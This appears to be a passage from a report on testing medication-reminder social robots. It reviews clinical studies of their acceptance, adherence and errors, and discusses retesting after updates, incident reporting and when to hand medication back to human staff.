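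Testers measure how long it takes to find a fault by giving the log of a planted failure to an engineer who doesn't know the cause. They record the time until she names the right component and how often she names a wrong one. If a patient takes a tablet every morning and finding the fault takes three days, someone else has to oversee three doses.

### What clinical studies have measured

Tests need to measure acceptance, adherence, safety and correctability separately. Patients may like a robot that doesn't help them take their medicine, and a robot that improves adherence on average may still give some patients dangerous advice.

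A Dutch hospital pilot mainly measured acceptance. For *A GPT-reinforced social robot for patient communication*, van 't Klooster, Capasso and colleagues (2026) connected a Furhat, the talking head from the Uppsala experiment, to an OpenAI language model. The robot answered questions about osteoarthritis, a disease that wears down the joints, using only websites that the hospital's rheumatology department had approved. Twenty people aged 20 to 55 first tried it at a university laboratory in a simulated conversation about taking medicines. Their ratings suggested that its speed and predictability needed improvement. The researchers then switched from GPT-3.5 to the faster GPT-4o and from Wi-Fi to a cable, and had the robot say "I will think about it" while it waited for the model.

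In the hospital, 21 patients aged 43 to 77 and seven professionals used the new version. Patients rated it 2.13 on average and professionals 1.89, on a scale from −3 to 3 where anything above 1.5 counts as a positive experience. Two professionals noted that the robot gave a lot of advice at once, sometimes four or five things in one sentence. One comment was about the pronunciation of technical terms. Unclear pronunciation of medicine names could become a safety problem.

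The pilot had no control group, and the researchers didn't test what patients had learned. They say that using approved websites addressed hallucination, but a model can still misstate the content of a correct page. Both groups rated the robot's accuracy fairly highly, but the patients' ratings are weak evidence because people who ask a question often can't judge the answer.

Studies of Hyodol, a soft doll about 38 centimetres tall with the character of a grandchild, have measured medication adherence. *Exploring the Use of Socially Assistive Robot* (Lee, 2025) reports on 45 Korean Americans with an average age of 82.6 who lived with the doll for four months. They reported taking their medicines more reliably afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so the reported improvement could also come from taking part in a study or from a wish to please the researchers.

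It is unclear how many people this result is based on. In *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots*, Lee, Yun and Park (2024) describe 41 people who received a doll. Six returned it within a week, and of the 35 who finished the study, 24 kept it and 11 gave it back. Kim, Choi and Park report 30 participants in a paper with the same title. Lee, Yun and Park also write that higher scores mean lower adherence, yet they treat increases of 0.81 among those who kept the doll and 0.52 among those who returned it as improvements. They may have reversed the scale before calculating the change.

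The doll in this pilot played recorded sentences and couldn't hold a two-way conversation, so the results contain no evidence about misheard answers. It sometimes gave wrong information about the weather or the season, and users tended to forgive these mistakes. Forgiving a mistake about the weather is harmless, but patients who are equally forgiving about a wrong dose time may not report it.

A larger study in rural South Korea, *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025), followed 278 people for about six months, again without a control group. Participants' self-reported adherence rose from 11.2 to 12.2 out of 20, but they also received home care and video consultations, so the rise can't be attributed to the robot alone.

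The strongest evidence on adherence is a randomised trial from New Zealand. Broadbent, Garrett and colleagues (2018), in *Using Robots at Home to Support Patients With Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease*, assigned 60 patients with this lung disease to four months of usual care, with or without an iRobi robot. The robot reminded patients to take their medicines and do their exercises. Both groups had inhalers that recorded each use electronically, so the main adherence figures didn't depend on anyone's memory.

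Patients with the robot took 48.5 per cent of the prescribed puffs from their long-acting inhalers, compared with 29.5 per cent in the control group (p = 0.03). After the researchers adjusted for some differences between the groups in previous hospital stays and other illnesses, the difference was 20 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval from 2 points in favour of usual care to 43 points in favour of the robot; p = 0.07). This comparison included about 45 patients. The number of days in hospital, the trial's primary outcome, didn't differ significantly between the groups.

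Alongside the robot, two part-time physiotherapists monitored the data and telephoned patients who missed several doses in a row. In one case, a physiotherapist saw that a patient had used a reliever inhaler more than 30 times within minutes, and the follow-up led to a change of medicine. The trial therefore tested the robot and the staff together, and some or all of the benefit may have come from the staff.

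In another randomised pilot, with 229 surgical patients in Slovenia, Mlakar, Smrke and colleagues (2025) tested a robot with scripted conversations (*A randomized pilot study evaluating socially assistive robot effects on patient engagement*). Changes in patients' engagement and ratings of care didn't differ significantly from those in the control group. The researchers observed no harms, but they didn't measure adherence.

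Few trials have tested whether a robot helps older people manage an illness. The 2019 review *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots* found 12 randomised trials with older adults, only one of which focused on managing an illness. Most studies are also short. In the 2026 review *Humanoid Robot–Assisted Support for Health Care in Older Adults*, 30 of the 55 studies that gave a duration lasted a week or less, which is hardly long enough for the novelty to wear off or for the robot to lose a stored correction.

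Trials of automatic dispensers are only a partial substitute. *A Systematic Review on Pill and Medication Dispensers from a Human-Centered Perspective* describes a randomised trial of the Medido dispenser for people with Parkinson's disease. Physical disability improved in older and more severely affected users, but other patients showed no significant difference from usual care, and many measurements were missing. Dispenser studies may also leave out the people most likely to make mistakes. In the Finnish trial described in *Effect of robot for medication management on home care professionals’ use*, staff didn't offer the device to clients with memory disorders or poor eyesight.

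| Study | Acceptance | Adherence | Safety | Correctability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van 't Klooster and colleagues, Furhat | Ratings and interviews | Not measured | Perceived accuracy only | Not measured |
| Blavette and colleagues, ARI | Ratings | Not measured | Conversation errors, not harm | Not measured |
| Lee, Hyodol | Interviews | Self-report | Not measured | Not measured |
| Jung and colleagues, Hyodol | Ratings | Self-report | Not measured | Not measured |
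| Broadbent and colleagues, iRobi | Interviews | Electronic inhalers and self-report | Harms and technical faults | Not measured |
| Mlakar and colleagues, surgical robot study | Ratings | Not measured | Harms | Not measured |

### Retesting after an update

Test results apply to the version that the testers used. The laboratory ratings of the Furhat, for example, describe a system that none of the hospital patients interacted with. *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups*, a 2026 pilot, uses an upgraded version of Hyodol with a chatbot, so the findings on recorded sentences may no longer apply.

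The Paris study shows that an update can both improve a robot and introduce a new kind of error. In the first part of the study, ARI used a conventional dialogue system. In the second, the team installed a language model, Vicuna-13B, and improved some other components.

| Result | Before, 36 exchanges | After, 94 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 27.8% | 70.2% |
| Comprehension failure | 47.2% | 17.0% |
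| Inappropriate answer | 36.1% | 14.9% |
| Unfinished answer | 0% | 14.9% |
| Technical error | 11.1% | 11.7% |

Different patients took part before and after the update, so the language model may not explain the whole improvement. After the update, ARI also had a new problem with unfinished sentences. It told one patient that the toilets were on the left "as you come out of" and stopped. A medication robot that says "Take two tablets" but stops before "only if the nurse agrees" would be dangerous, even if its overall error rate had fallen by half.

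A manufacturer can check an update for new errors by running the same recordings through the old and new versions. For example, if the old version makes 30 errors in 1,000 recordings and the new one makes 20, with eight in common, the update has fixed 22 errors and introduced 12. The manufacturer should examine all 12 and reject the update if any of them could cause a harmful dose, because a lower error rate doesn't help the patients harmed by the new errors.

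How much to retest should depend on what has changed. A new speech recogniser requires new recordings from each patient group and another test of the whole chain. A new instruction for the language model can affect any conversation, so it must be tested on the full set of written conversations, even if the engineer changed only one word. Results for the decision core remain valid if its rules and input format stay the same. But the 3,000 clean trials of the whole chain apply only to the old version, so the count restarts at zero.

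It's safest to install an approved update on a few robots first, when staff are around, and to keep the old version ready. The manufacturer also needs a way to detect changes that its suppliers don't announce. Each robot could send the same few dozen test sentences to the language model every night. If the answers vary more than usual, the robot would switch to buttons and recorded reminders until someone has run the tests.

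### Reporting incidents

Broadbent and colleagues reported no harms due to the robots, but one participant complained, "It would tell me to take medications I had already taken." The paper doesn't mention any ill effects from these prompts or explain what caused them. The same prompt could have led to an overdose if the medicine had been stronger and the patient more obedient.

A reporting system should include near misses as well as injuries. Each report should state what the robot did wrong, which medicine was involved, the software version, what stopped the error and whether the patient noticed it. Reporting should also be easy. For example, a patient could press a button labelled "Something's wrong" and a nurse could add the details later. The hospital should send every report to the manufacturer, and device law requires manufacturers to report serious incidents to the authorities.

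The absence of reported harm in a small study is weak evidence of safety. The New Zealand team delivered robots to 27 homes and reported no injuries. Even if staff would have noticed every injury, the true rate could still be about one injury per ten homes over four months.

Public incident records cover far more devices, but they have other gaps. In the United States, the FDA publishes reports about medical devices in a database called MAUDE. A report can alert a manufacturer to a kind of failure it hadn't considered, and several similar reports can justify an investigation. But nobody can calculate an error rate from them, because many incidents go unreported and the database doesn't include how many exchanges went well. A report also doesn't prove that the device caused the harm.

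These gaps are especially large for robots that give reminders. When a robot falls on someone, the injury is obvious and there is a witness. But if a robot fails to remind a patient to take her blood-pressure tablet and she has a stroke weeks later, her family may not connect the stroke with the robot. A robot sold as a companion may also not count as a medical device, in which case nobody has to report its errors to such a database. An empty record could therefore mean that the robot is safe, that few people use it, or that people mistake its errors for the patient's own forgetfulness.

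### When to return to human-only care

Before the first patient uses the robot, a hospital or home-care service should decide which events will end its role in medication. The robot should stop prompting a single patient if it reminds her to take a tablet she has already taken, at least until someone has found the cause. It should also stop if she suddenly becomes confused, or if she returns from hospital with a new list of medicines that no pharmacist has compared with the robot's schedule. All robots of the same type should stop giving medication prompts if a fault could affect other patients, if the logs have gaps, or if nobody is available to answer alerts.

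Staffing limits how closely robots can be monitored and how quickly their problems can be fixed. Half of the robots in the New Zealand trial had technical problems, which the physiotherapists spent 62 hours solving. They monitored the data only on weekdays from nine to five and told patients to deal with health problems at other times as they always had. This worked because ordinary care had continued alongside the robot. If a service has cut its evening visits, switching off the robot won't restore human care at those times.

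Human-only care has risks too. Patients in the trial's control group took less than a third of their prescribed long-acting puffs. If a robot's only fault is an occasional slow reply, removing it might do more harm than good. For a less serious fault, the service could turn off conversation and keep timed reminders with buttons, provided the schedule is reliable.

The handover needs a fixed order, because a nurse who starts giving tablets while the robot is still prompting could cause a double dose. The nurse should first turn off the robot's medication prompts, then print the schedule and the intake record, with every "unknown" dose marked. She then compares both with the pill box and the current prescription and asks the clinician about any dose she can't account for. Staff should practise and time the handover during the supervised pilot. If it takes two hours, they can't safely wait until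 a dose is due to start it.

The robot should resume its medication role only after the repaired version passes the relevant tests again. The manufacturer should also add the failure to the faults it plants during testing, so that a later update can't bring it back unnoticed.
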